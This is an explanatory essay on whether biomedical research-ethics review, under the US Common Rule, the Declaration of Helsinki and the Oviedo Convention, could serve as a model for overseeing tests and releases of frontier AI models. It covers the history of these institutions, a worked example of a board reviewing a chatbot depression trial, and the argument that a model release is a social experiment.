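# Can biomedical research ethics institutions serve as a template for overseeing frontier AI experiments?

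## What is ethics review of research, and why is it proposed for AI?

In ethics review, a committee examines a study on people before it starts, decides whether it may go ahead, and checks on it while it runs. Universities and hospitals use such committees for research in medicine, psychology and the social sciences. The committee is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and usually a research ethics committee elsewhere; "ethics board" covers both. Researchers send the board a protocol, a written plan of the study's aims, methods, risks and safeguards, and may not enrol anyone until the board approves it.

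The proposal to extend ethics review to AI rests on a comparison between AI companies and medical researchers. AI companies try out new systems on the public, often without knowing what the effects will be. Medicine already has institutions to oversee experiments on people, and it built them because researchers who wanted results had harmed their subjects. Linnet Taylor, a scholar of data governance, has drawn this comparison in an essay. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) of Google DeepMind argued more narrowly that AI researchers who recruit people for studies should start from the same American rules that govern medical and psychological research.

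How well the comparison holds depends on what a company is doing, because "testing an AI model" can mean at least four different things.

### Four kinds of AI activity

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and keep a lonely person company. Its developers therefore cannot list its uses in advance the way a drug company lists the conditions a new pill is meant to treat.

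The activity closest to medical research is a formal study, in which researchers invite people to take part, give them tasks to do with a model, record what happens and usually publish the result. An A/B test takes place on a live product. The company randomly splits its users into groups, gives each group a different version, and compares a measure such as how long people keep chatting. As in a clinical trial, random allocation lets the company attribute a difference between the groups to the difference between the versions. Users usually do not know about the test.

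A general release makes a model or an update available to everyone outside the company who wants it. It may have no comparison group or written hypothesis, but the company normally monitors how people use the model and changes it in response. Some companies start with a small or selected group and widen access in steps. A company may also run an internal test with no intended users, for example to see whether a model can break into a simulated computer network. Such a test has no participants, but if the model reaches systems beyond the simulation, the test can put bystanders (people or organisations outside the company) at risk.

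Ethics boards were developed for formal studies, and even for those, AI researchers have adopted ethics review unevenly. McKee used a language model to annotate every paper from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS for 2021–2022 and AAAI for 2021–2023. Roughly 9% of the papers had collected original data from people. Of those, 25.8% reported independent ethics review, 17.5% reported informed consent (voluntary agreement after an explanation of the study) and 24.6% reported paying participants. At NeurIPS, 53.6% of these papers reported review, compared with 9.9% at AAAI. Some teams may have gone through review without reporting it, and the model will have made some errors in annotating thousands of papers. The figures also cover only published papers, which leaves out nearly all A/B tests and releases.

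Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement over who is a participant. AI developers pay many online workers to label data and rate a model's answers. McKee notes that the Association for Computational Linguistics, a professional body for language technology, separates these annotators from "human subjects" in its checklist for responsible research. Treating them as participants would bring them under a board's protection. Corporate sponsorship adds another difficulty, because companies that study how people interact with their newest models may have participants sign confidentiality agreements. McKee argues that the legal language could deter someone from reporting a real risk even where the agreement allows it.

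### From Nuremberg to Belmont

Written rules about consent are older than ethics boards. *Recovering the History of Informed Consent for Data Science and Internet Industry* (Sedenberg and Hoffmann, 2016) traces them to Germany. In 1898 the physician Albert Neisser injected sex workers with serum from syphilis patients, without their consent, while looking for a way to prevent the disease. Partly in response, a Prussian directive of 1900 told hospitals to obtain "unambiguous consent" for any intervention that went beyond diagnosis, healing and immunisation. National guidelines of 1931 required written consent for all experiments on people. These rules were among the most advanced in the world, but Nazi doctors ignored them and soon committed the worst abuses. No body had the power to stop an experiment.

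After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The Nuremberg Code, drafted at the end of the trial in 1947, opens with the principle that "the voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential". It also lists what subjects should know before agreeing, including the experiment's nature, duration, purpose and foreseeable hazards. The Code makes individual experimenters responsible for compliance and does not provide for a review committee.

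In 1953 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, opened a hospital called the Clinical Center and set up one of the first boards to review research on people there. The hospital's doctors planned to study healthy volunteers as well as patients, and to infect some of them deliberately, so the work no longer fit the old assumption that a doctor acts for the patient's own good. Liability was another motive. Sedenberg and Hoffmann describe how Edward Rourke, a lawyer for the Center, pressed for documentation for more than a decade to protect the institution. In July 1966 the Surgeon General extended prior review to outside institutions by making it a condition of every research grant from the Public Health Service, the NIH's parent agency.

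That same agency was then running the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932 to 1972, its researchers followed several hundred poor black men in rural Alabama to record the course of untreated syphilis. According to *Read the Belmont Report*, published by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the men went without effective treatment long after it had become generally available, so that the study would not be interrupted. The study continued for six years after the Surgeon General's order and ended only after the press exposed it.

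Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutional review boards for funded research and created a national commission to work out the principles behind their reviews. In the Belmont Report, issued in 1979, the commission set out three broad principles and tied each to a practical requirement, because its members thought detailed codes were often hard to apply and sometimes conflicted.

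Respect for persons requires treating people as able to make their own decisions and protecting those whose ability to do so is limited, such as young children or people with certain illnesses. Informed consent follows from this principle. The commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, so a signature on a form that the signer could not understand does not meet the standard.

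The commission defined beneficence as an obligation to avoid harm, maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. In practice, this calls for a systematic assessment of risks and benefits. The commission acknowledged that finding out what is harmful can itself expose people to harm, so someone has to judge when the knowledge is worth the risk. In that judgment, risks and benefits to the immediate subjects normally carry special weight, although benefits to others can sometimes justify a study as long as the subjects' rights are protected.

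Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, poor ward patients served as research subjects while private patients received most of the improved care. The Tuskegee study repeated the pattern, since syphilis was not confined to the group the researchers chose. Justice therefore requires selecting subjects fairly, and the commission warned against choosing people because they are easy to reach or manipulate.

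The commission also said that a board should review any activity that contains any element of research. But in a footnote it declined to make policy on "social experimentation", because the problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research, and left the matter to a successor body. An AI release that changes how millions of people work or confide in others is arguably closer to social experimentation than to a drug trial.

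McKee keeps all three principles for AI studies, renaming the first "autonomy", and adds accountability as a fourth because of the role of companies. A technology firm has a commercial interest in the results and far more money, lawyers and technical knowledge than the people it studies, who may have little recourse if something goes wrong.

### One study before an ethics board

The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects (45 CFR 46), turned the principles into procedures. To see how it works, suppose that psychologists at an American university have NIH funding to test whether a chatbot can relieve depression. A company lends them one built on a frontier model. They plan to recruit 200 adults with moderate depression and randomly assign half to talk with the chatbot daily for eight weeks, while the other half get access afterwards.

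The university must first establish whether the Common Rule covers the study. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the Rule applies to research involving human subjects that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Research means, roughly, a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains, uses or generates. The depression trial meets both definitions, and its NIH funding brings it under the Rule. The university must have given the government a written assurance of compliance and, before the first participant starts, must certify that a board has approved this study.

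The next question is how much review the study needs. The lightest level is exemption, which covers categories of research that the government considers low-risk. An anonymous survey of therapists about chatbots would qualify. So could an analysis of existing chat logs, if the researchers record nothing that identifies the users, do not contact them and do not try to re-identify them. Another category covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. These must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have lasting ill effects. The Rule's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles under noise. The study does not fit this category because it involves eight weeks of daily conversation about a person's depression.

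The middle route is expedited review, in which the board's chair or one or more experienced members decide without a meeting. A study qualifies if its type of research is on a published federal list and it involves no more than minimal risk. Under the Rule, risk is minimal if the probability and size of the expected harm are no greater than what people face in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Expedited reviewers can approve a study or require changes, but only the full board can reject it.

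The psychologists might argue for this route because many people already talk to chatbots about their troubles every day. A cautious reviewer would answer that some participants may become suicidal during the trial, and that a bad reply then could contribute to a death. The second argument seems better for people recruited because they are depressed, but the definition leaves room for both. Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) report in *Chat-IRB?* that boards do send very similar studies down different routes, with one holding a full review where another grants an exemption. The lines between routes may also change. HHS announced in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it was considering revising the Common Rule to widen exemptions for certain low-risk research. Gill (2026), a critic of the plan, reported in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for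 Human Research Subjects* that the proposed text was still unpublished on 20 September 2026.

The depression trial goes to the full board. Section 46.107 of the Common Rule requires the board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds, including at least one whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and one who has no tie to the institution, either personally or through immediate family. A board that regularly reviews research on vulnerable groups must consider including someone who knows those groups well. A member with a conflicting interest, such as a psychiatrist who advised the chatbot company, may answer the board's questions about a project but may not otherwise take part in reviewing it. The board may invite outside specialists, such as a machine-learning engineer who can explain how the model fails, but they do not vote.

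To approve a study, the Rule requires a majority of the board's members to attend the meeting, including at least one non-scientist, and a majority of those present to vote in favour. A board of five can therefore meet with three members and approve a study with two votes, and the independent member need not be present. Many boards are larger and more careful, but an AI company that copied only the legal minimum could have its own employees approve its experiments. The Rule also lets an institution rely on a board run by another organisation, if the two put their division of responsibilities in writing.

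At the meeting, the members check the trial against the criteria in section 46.111(a). They can approve it only if they find that it satisfies every criterion that applies.

| What the board must find | What it means for the depression trial |
|---|---|
| The design is sound and keeps risks to subjects as low as possible | The researchers screen out people in immediate danger of suicide, and a clinician on call receives any alarming message |
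| Risks are reasonable in relation to benefits for the subjects and the importance of the knowledge | The possible relief, and what the trial would teach, justify the danger of bad advice and the delay for the waiting group |
| Selection of subjects is equitable | The researchers do not recruit only patients who cannot afford a therapist |
| The researchers will seek informed consent | Participants learn that they will talk to a machine, what could go wrong, what other treatments exist and that they may leave at any time |
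| The researchers will document consent, or have a valid waiver | Each participant signs a form, on paper or electronically |
| Where appropriate, the plan provides for safety monitoring of the data | Someone checks depression scores and flagged conversations during the trial, without waiting for the end |
| Where appropriate, the plan protects privacy and confidentiality | The protocol states who at the company can read the conversations and whether it may train models on them |

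A further paragraph calls for additional safeguards when subjects are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. The board weighs only risks that come from the research itself. It does not count the ordinary dangers of depression or, under a separate clause, the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained.

The board can approve the trial, require modifications or reject it, in which case it must give written reasons and let the researchers respond. University officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. Under the same rule in a company, the chief executive could cancel a release but could not force one through against the review board's decision. That rule would change corporate practice more than most other features of the medical system.

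Suppose the board asks for a faster response to suicidal messages, the researchers agree, and the trial begins. If research needed full-board review, the board must review it again at intervals suited to the risk, and at least once a year. These reviews end when the only work left is analyzing data or collecting follow-up data from routine care, unless the board decides otherwise. The board can also send someone to observe the research or the consent process.

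For a chatbot, the rule on changes would matter more than the annual review, because software can change a lot in a year. Researchers must report proposed changes promptly and may not make them before the board approves, except to remove an apparent immediate hazard to subjects. If the company replaced the model behind the chatbot in week three, participants would be receiving a different treatment from the one in the protocol. The researchers would need either a frozen version of the model or the board's approval for the update. A minor change can go through expedited review, but it may be hard to tell whether an update is minor, because a new version can behave differently in ways its developers have not noticed. The revision HHS is considering would also add flexibility for *de minimis* changes to a protocol, meaning those too small to matter.

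Now suppose the chatbot encourages a participant to stop taking an antidepressant, and the participant ends up in hospital. Clinicians would call this an adverse event. The Common Rule has a broader category, "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others", and the institution must have written procedures for promptly reporting such problems to the board, its own officials, the funding agency and the federal Office for Human Research Protections. The words "or others" matter for AI because they would cover a participant's partner or child endangered by the chatbot's advice, even though that person never joined the trial.

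After such a report, the board can suspend or terminate its approval. Section 46.113 allows this when researchers depart from the board's requirements or when a study has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects. The board must state its reasons and promptly report the decision to the researchers, the institution and the agency. eCFR's *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research* still contained this provision in June 2026. But board members do not watch the conversations, so a harm that the researchers fail to notice or report will not lead to a suspension.

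### Where the board's power comes from

Researchers obey an ethics board largely because of what they could lose if they didn't, since the board has no police and imposes no fines. In the United States, there are two main sources of pressure to comply.

One means of enforcement is control over research money. Under HHS's version of the Common Rule, federal funds may not go to research on human subjects that doesn't meet the Rule's requirements. If an institution materially fails to comply, the agency can suspend or end its support for the project. When judging later applications, the agency can also consider that failure, along with a researcher's serious failures to protect subjects, even in research that no federal rule covered. The university running the depression trial depends on grants across many departments, so it has strong reasons to make sure its psychologists follow the rules.

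The government can also require ethics review through its power to approve medical products for sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines and medical devices, issued its own rules for ethics boards in *Protection of Human Subjects; Standards for Institutional Review Boards for Clinical Investigations* (1981). eCFR's *Part 56—Institutional Review Boards*, the current version, covers trials of experimental drugs and devices that the FDA regulates, as well as trials that support applications for research or marketing permits. These rules apply regardless of who pays for the trial. If the company dropped the university, financed the trial itself and sought approval to market the chatbot as a treatment for depression, the NIH grant would no longer require it to obey an ethics board, but the FDA's rules would.

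The FDA enforces the requirement partly through its power to refuse to consider a trial that lacked proper review when a company applies for a permit. Under the regulation in FindLaw's *Circumstances in which IRB review is required*, the company must still submit the results if another rule requires it. An unreviewed trial can therefore be useless as evidence that the company's product works but still give the regulator evidence that it does harm. Because a trial can take years and cost a lot of money, this gives companies a strong reason to seek a board's review before starting one.

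Review procedures differ somewhat between federally supported research and industry trials. Since January 2020, federally supported research at several American institutions has generally had to use a single review board for its domestic part. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (June 2026) set out plans to speed up early trials, including a single board for industry trials at several sites. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) reported that this change would need formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year.

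Both levers work because the researcher needs a grant or a licence from the government. A company that pays for its own A/B tests and releases a general-purpose chatbot without presenting it as a medical treatment may need neither. It could set up a board with the same members, criteria and forms as the university's, but its executives could still overrule or dissolve it unless a law, a contract or a regulator stopped them.

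## What do the Declaration of Helsinki and the Oviedo Convention require?

The American rules apply to a study if it has a federal grant or is part of an application to the FDA. Two international texts apply to medical research whoever funds it. The Declaration of Helsinki is a statement of principles by the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations. The Oviedo Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The two texts contain many of the same protections.

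### The Declaration of Helsinki

The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. According to the association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, the 1975 revision introduced independent review committees, which were absent from the first version. The working group for the latest revision held eight regional and topical meetings, including one in Tel Aviv on big data, machine learning and AI, but the text that the General Assembly adopted in October 2024 contains no rule specific to AI.

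The current version, the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), extends beyond doctors. Paragraph 2 calls on all individuals, teams and organisations involved in medical research to uphold the principles, which would include a technology company doing such research. But the principles cover only medical research, and paragraph 7 describes its purpose as understanding diseases, improving prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and advancing health. That description covers the depression trial but not a test of which chatbot personality keeps people subscribed.

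Under the same paragraph, the rights and interests of each participant always come before these purposes. Paragraph 16 allows risky research if the importance of the objective outweighs the risks and burdens to participants. Together, the two paragraphs mean that valuable knowledge can justify a risk that a person has accepted, but not hiding a danger or keeping someone in a study against their will. If an AI company argued that it would learn from a risky release how to make later models safer, that would help show under the Declaration that the objective was important, but the company would still owe today's users full protection. Urgency would not help the company's case much either, because paragraph 8 holds researchers to the same principles during public health emergencies.

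Under paragraph 9 of the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers are always responsible for protecting participants, "even though they have given consent". A company that relied on a warning in its terms of service would not meet this standard.

Paragraphs 17 and 18 of the Declaration govern risk throughout a study. Researchers must first assess the predictable risks and burdens to the people and groups involved, and compare them with the foreseeable benefits. They may not begin unless they are confident that they have assessed the risks adequately and can manage them. During the study, they must monitor and document the risks continuously. If the risks come to outweigh the potential benefits, or if the outcome is conclusively proven early, they must "assess whether to continue, modify or immediately stop the research". The Declaration sets no threshold for ending a study, so any fixed stopping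 rule must come from the protocol.

Frontier developers would find paragraph 18 hard to satisfy for a general release, because they can hardly be confident about the risks of uses they cannot foresee. The paragraph is much easier to satisfy for a study with one use, a few hundred participants and a clinician on call.

Paragraph 23 of the Declaration requires a research ethics committee to approve the research before it begins. The committee must work transparently and be independent enough to resist undue influence from the researcher or the sponsor. It must also have adequate resources, suitably trained members, familiarity with local circumstances and at least one member of the general public. The Common Rule requires a member whose main concerns are nonscientific, a seat the university's own lawyer could fill. The Declaration's wording suggests someone less connected to the institution,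 although it does not define "general public".

The committee can monitor a study, recommend changes, suspend it or withdraw approval. Researchers may not amend the protocol without its approval. Unlike the Common Rule, the Declaration makes no exception for changes that remove an immediate hazard. Read literally, this means that if a chatbot in a study began to encourage self-harm, researchers could switch it off but could not patch it until the committee approved the change. When research crosses borders, committees in both the sponsoring and the host countries must approve it, so a company that ran one medical study on users in thirty countries would need approval in all of them.

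Paragraph 15 of the Declaration requires appropriate compensation and treatment for participants who are harmed by taking part. It doesn't limit this to cases where someone was at fault, and it doesn't specify who pays. The protocol must describe the arrangements, and participants must hear about them before they agree. The Common Rule is weaker. For research above minimal risk, it requires only that participants learn whether any compensation is available.

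The Declaration of Helsinki also requires researchers to register each study in a public database before recruiting the first participant (paragraph 35) and to make negative and inconclusive results public as well as positive ones (paragraph 36). Outsiders can then see which registered studies have no reported results and ask why. AI companies have no such duties for their A/B tests. If a company found that a more affectionate chatbot made some users lonelier, it could drop the feature without telling anyone, and a competitor could repeat the experiment on its own users.

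Paragraph 37, the last in the Declaration of Helsinki, covers doctors who try an unproven intervention on an individual patient because approved options have failed and the patient cannot join a trial. The doctor must first seek expert advice, weigh the risks and benefits, and obtain informed consent. Doctors must also record and share data when appropriate, and the intervention should afterwards be studied for safety and effectiveness. They must never use such interventions to get around the protections for research participants.

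People already use general-purpose chatbots in a similar way, for instance when they cannot find or afford a therapist. Paragraph 37 does not apply to this use because no doctor prescribes the chatbot. But an AI rule could borrow its principle that whoever offers an untested remedy outside a trial has a duty to find out whether it works and to share what they learn.

### The Oviedo Convention

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) is called the Oviedo Convention after the Spanish city where it opened for signature. It came into force in December 1999. Article 2 ranks a person's interests and welfare above "the sole interest of society or science", which is close to the Declaration's paragraph 7. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) states that the individual's interests take priority in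 principle when they conflict with those of science or society, which come immediately after.

Article 5 of the Oviedo Convention forbids any intervention in the health field without free and informed consent. The person must first receive appropriate information about the intervention's purpose, nature, consequences and risks, and may withdraw consent at any time. The article covers ordinary treatment as well as research, so a doctor cannot avoid asking for consent by describing an experiment as care.

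For research, Article 16 adds five conditions, all of which a project must meet:

1. No alternative of comparable effectiveness to research on humans exists.
2. The risks to the person are not disproportionate to the potential benefits of the research.
3. The competent body has approved the project after an independent examination of its scientific merit, including the importance of its aim, and a multidisciplinary review of its ethics.
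4. The participants have received information about their rights and legal safeguards.
5. They have given express, specific and documented consent, which they may withdraw at any time.

The first condition has no direct counterpart in the Common Rule's approval criteria. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (2005), which comments on a later protocol to the treaty, gives computer modelling and research on animals as examples of alternatives. For a chatbot, the obvious alternative is a simulated user, so a company would have to explain why thousands of test conversations between its model and other models could not answer its question. It could do this for some questions, such as whether people become lonelier over three months of use, because a simulated user does not become lonelier. The third condition would be harder for commercial tests to meet, because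 a reviewer must judge the importance of the aim and may not consider longer chat sessions important.

Governments have little room to relax these conditions. Article 26 lets states restrict many of the treaty's rights by law when necessary for public safety, the prevention of crime, public health or the rights of others, but not those in Articles 16 and 17. A government could not waive consent to a study even if society needed the results quickly.

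Article 17 of the Oviedo Convention protects people who lack the capacity to consent, which can include children and adults with certain illnesses. Research on them must have the potential to directly benefit their health, and researchers must be unable to get comparable results from people who can consent. A representative or a body named in law must authorise participation in writing, and the person must not object. In exceptional cases, a study without direct benefit may go ahead if it involves only minimal risk and burden. It must also have the potential to significantly improve understanding of the person's condition and eventually help that person or others of the same age or with the same condition. An AI company could not apply this article if it cannot tell which of its users are twelve years old or having a psychotic episode.

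Articles 23 to 25 deal with breaches. States must provide courts that can prevent or stop an unlawful infringement at short notice. Someone who suffers "undue damage" from an intervention is entitled to fair compensation under the conditions set by national law. States must also provide appropriate sanctions. The treaty doesn't specify their size or whether they should be criminal, so the same breach may lead to a fine in one country and a professional ban in another.

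Article 28 requires governments to ensure that the fundamental questions raised by biology and medicine receive appropriate public discussion, and that consultation takes place on possible applications. According to the Council of Europe commentary, this is because the community must recognise and endorse choices about how to apply new developments. An ethics board reviews one project at a time and has no mandate to settle such questions. But Article 28 sets no procedure and gives the public no veto, so a government could probably comply even if it ignored most of the replies to its consultation.

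Under Article 29 of the Oviedo Convention, the European Court of Human Rights may give advisory opinions on legal questions about how to interpret the treaty, without direct reference to a case pending in a court. Only the government of a party, or the treaty's committee by a two-thirds majority of votes cast, can request an opinion.

### Does the 2005 Protocol cover a companion chatbot?

The Oviedo Convention's detailed rules on research are in the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (2005). An ethics committee must examine each project in every state where any of the research takes place, and must give reasons for its opinion. Before consenting, participants must be told who funds the study, what commercial uses are foreseen and what the ethics committee concluded. Article 22 requires researchers to assess people's health beforehand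 and exclude those at increased risk. Article 24 calls for a new examination if events during a study justify one, and this may lead to changes, fresh consent or an end to the research.

Article 17 of the Protocol also defines research as minimal risk if it can be expected to have, at most, "a very slight and temporary negative impact" on the person's health. The American definition compares the risk with what people face in daily life or in routine examinations. As more people confide in chatbots, a company could argue that the dangers of doing so are part of daily life, and that more experiments therefore count as minimal risk. The European definition does not depend on people's habits, but it applies more narrowly. The Protocol uses it mainly for people who cannot consent and for other groups who need special protection, such as prisoners.

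Article 2 is the part most relevant to AI. It applies the Protocol to all research in the health field that involves interventions on people. Interventions include physical ones and anything else done to a participant that carries "a risk to the psychological health of the person concerned", so a conversation can be an intervention.

Suppose a company offers a companion chatbot that remembers its users, asks about their day and tells them it missed them. An experiment with this product falls under the Protocol only if it is an intervention, is research and is in the health field.

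The company may well be carrying out an intervention. The Council of Europe commentary defines the term broadly, including questionnaires and interviews if intimate questions could cause psychological harm. It excludes "slight and temporary emotional distress", which would cover irritation at a chatbot's new tone of voice. Lasting dependence on the chatbot, or depression that worsened after it abruptly changed character, would count as harm. The text requires only a risk of such harm, so a board would not have to wait until a user had been harmed.

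Whether the experiment is research depends on its purpose. According to the commentary, a biomedical researcher primarily wants to advance knowledge so that patients in general may benefit, while a doctor practising medicine wants only to help the patient. A company that compares two versions of a product may have neither aim. The commentary also excludes studies that collect information for purely statistical purposes, such as audits of a healthcare system. The company would have a poor case for calling its A/B test an audit, because the test changes what people experience, while an audit counts what is already happening. A better argument that the test isn't research would be that the company wants to improve its own product and has no interest in new scientific knowledge.

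The requirement that research be in the health field is the hardest to apply. According to the commentary, which is not an authoritative interpretation, the field is difficult to delimit exactly. The commentary gives a non-exhaustive list of examples: studies of the mechanisms of health and disease, and diagnostic, therapeutic, preventive and epidemiological studies. On the most natural reading, different experiments with the same chatbot would be classified as follows.

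| What the company tests | Risk to psychological health | Health field | Does the Protocol apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether eight weeks of conversation relieve depression | Yes, for example from a bad reply in a crisis | Yes, as a therapeutic study | Yes |
| Whether the chatbot eases loneliness after bereavement, to prevent depression | Likely, if some users come to depend on it | Probably, as preventive research | Probably |
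| Which of two personalities keeps users talking longer | Possible, for the same reason | Doubtful, because the aim is commercial | Probably not |
| Which of two greetings users prefer | At most slight and temporary annoyance | No | No |

The loneliness study and the personality test could use the same software on the same people and carry the same risk of dependence. The Protocol would probably still cover only the loneliness study, because that company hoped to help its users, while the other hoped to keep them online. A national authority might disregard the second company's description of its purpose, since the commentary defines an intervention broadly enough to include interactions that concern people's "well being" in any setting for scientific research. But a company with good lawyers would have a fair chance of staying outside the Protocol's scope.

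The Protocol is therefore more useful as a source of wording than as existing protection. A legislator could adopt its test of psychological harm, which suits chatbots well, and drop the restriction to the health field. Other provisions would need more work. For example, Article 21 requires a qualified clinical professional to supervise the research, which makes sense for a companion chatbot but much less for a model that writes software.

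### How each text binds

The WMA is a private association and cannot punish anyone for breaching the Declaration. Under paragraph 10, no national legal requirement should reduce the Declaration's protections, but the WMA cannot overrule a parliament. The Declaration takes effect when other institutions choose to apply it.

Journals can help enforce the Declaration of Helsinki. Paragraph 36 calls on them to reject reports of research that does not follow its principles, and the European Association of Science Editors has endorsed the World Medical Association text. Academics who need publications therefore have a strong reason to comply. Regulators and legislators can also write the Declaration into their rules or remove it. The FDA once used it as a standard for certain foreign trials, then replaced it in 2008 with a separate standard, good clinical practice. A company that never submits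 its A/B tests to a journal or a medical regulator faces none of this pressure.

The Oviedo Convention legally binds the states that are party to it. Each state must bring its national law into line with the treaty, and hospitals and companies must then obey that law. According to the Council of Europe commentary, courts in many states may also be able to apply some provisions directly, especially those that set out individual rights. Whether a patient can rely on Article 16 in court therefore depends on the country's constitution.

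Nobody can bring a complaint to the Strasbourg court for a breach of the Oviedo Convention itself. However, the Council of Europe's *The Oviedo Convention and human rights principles regarding health* describes how the court has used it to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, the older and more general treaty under which individuals can complain. A participant could argue that the state had failed to protect the right to private life, and the judges could consult the Oviedo Convention to decide what that right requires in medicine. The complaint would be against the state, not the company that ran the experiment.

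The treaty also lacks ratification by many European countries. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) listed 31 ratifications in November 2025, the latest by Armenia. Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine had signed without ratifying. Germany, the United Kingdom, Austria, Belgium and Ireland had not signed. Overheid.nl's *Convention on human rights and biomedicine*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, still showed 31 in October 2026.

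Germany has not joined the Oviedo Convention, but this does not show indifference to research ethics. *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, by DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, describes a fierce controversy there over the treaty. Critics objected that it allows some research on people who cannot consent, although most ethicists and lawyers considered their sweeping criticism mistaken.

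The Protocol has even fewer parties, with thirteen ratifications by November 2025, including those of Norway, Portugal, Hungary and Türkiye. France, home of the AI developer Mistral, has ratified the Convention but has not signed the Protocol. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, has signed neither. An American company that ran a health study on people in Norway would be subject to Norwegian law, but the treaty does not require the American government to supervise what the company does at home.

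### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In 2024 the Council of Europe also adopted a framework convention on AI to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention is not limited to health and, according to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), covers every stage in the life of an AI system, from design through testing and deployment to retirement. A companion chatbot would therefore fall within its subject matter whatever the company hoped to learn from it. However, Article 3 exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

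Article 16 of the AI convention requires states to adopt or maintain measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks to those three values. The measures must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. They must also be "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and probable the harm is. This resembles the Declaration's duty to assess and monitor risks, but each government decides what a developer has to do.

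The AI convention does not require an independent committee to approve experiments in advance, nor does it require informed consent before a system is tested on people. According to its explanatory report, the drafters did not intend to create new human rights or human rights obligations. States may rely on existing laws, and their measures may include non-binding guidance, industry agreements or internal procedures. A state that let researchers experiment on patients without review or consent would breach the Oviedo Convention, but the AI convention would allow a state to let a company test a new chatbot personality on a million people without either, as long as the state had suitable measures for managing the risks.

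A state can also choose whether to apply the treaty's main obligations directly to private companies or address the risks of their activities through other appropriate measures. According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway has declared it will apply the obligations to private actors, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The European Union will apply the obligations through its AI Act and other EU law.

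The AI convention's 21 signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, which all stayed out of the Oviedo Convention. But signing does not make a state a party, and the treaty is not yet in force. It will enter into force three months or slightly more after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the European Union's ratification on 15 May 2026. That was still the only one in late October, and *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) listed no others for November. The Union is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so all three required member-state ratifications are still missing.

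## Is releasing an AI model to the public an experiment?

Medical ethics rules protect people who take part in research. A company that releases a chatbot can say that it is selling a product, so the rules do not concern it. Some philosophers and sociologists of technology would answer that the release is itself an experiment. Their argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can know all the important effects of a new model before people use it.
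2. The release exposes people to those effects.
3. The developer observes what happens and learns from it.
4. The release is therefore an experiment on the people it exposes.
5. The developer therefore owes these people what experimenters owe their subjects.

The factual premises for calling a release an experiment are fairly strong. *Prototype Ethics* (Mollen, 2025), a dissertation on testing technology outside the laboratory, explains why developers cannot foresee everything. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, may cover only abilities that the testers already know about. They cannot measure effects such as job losses, which depend on what employers do with a model. Developers also cannot always predict a large model's abilities from a smaller version, although researchers dispute how many apparent surprises are real. Users and bystanders bear the effects, and a company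 that runs a chatbot on its own servers can usually see how people use it. The dispute is mostly about whether these facts make the release an experiment and, if so, what duties follow.

### From engineering ethics to generative AI

The philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger called engineering a form of social experimentation in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983. They proposed informed consent as the main test of whether such an experiment is acceptable.

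The German sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer came to a similar idea from the study of science. Their paper *Society as a laboratory* (1994) argued that society lets scientists make mistakes freely because their experiments normally stay in the laboratory, where the damage is small or reversible. But some technologies can only be fully tested in use, and then society bears the consequences of errors. In 1975, a candle that workers were using to look for leaks started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. A major safety study the year before had not considered that burning cable insulation could start a major accident. It took an accident that their safety theories were supposed to prevent for engineers to run simulations that took candles into account, which revealed unexpected deficiencies in almost all American reactors.

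To avoid calling every social change an experiment, Krohn and Weyer set three conditions. An experiment needs a theoretical design with hypotheses about what will happen, a situation that can test them, and an organised research process with links to scientific institutions. No single actor has to plan all three, so a commercial project can form part of an experiment. A frontier AI company comes close to meeting the conditions because it predicts how its model will behave, records what the model does and employs researchers to study the results. However, Krohn and Weyer also expect the test situation to include controlled variation, which is missing when a company releases a model to everyone at once.

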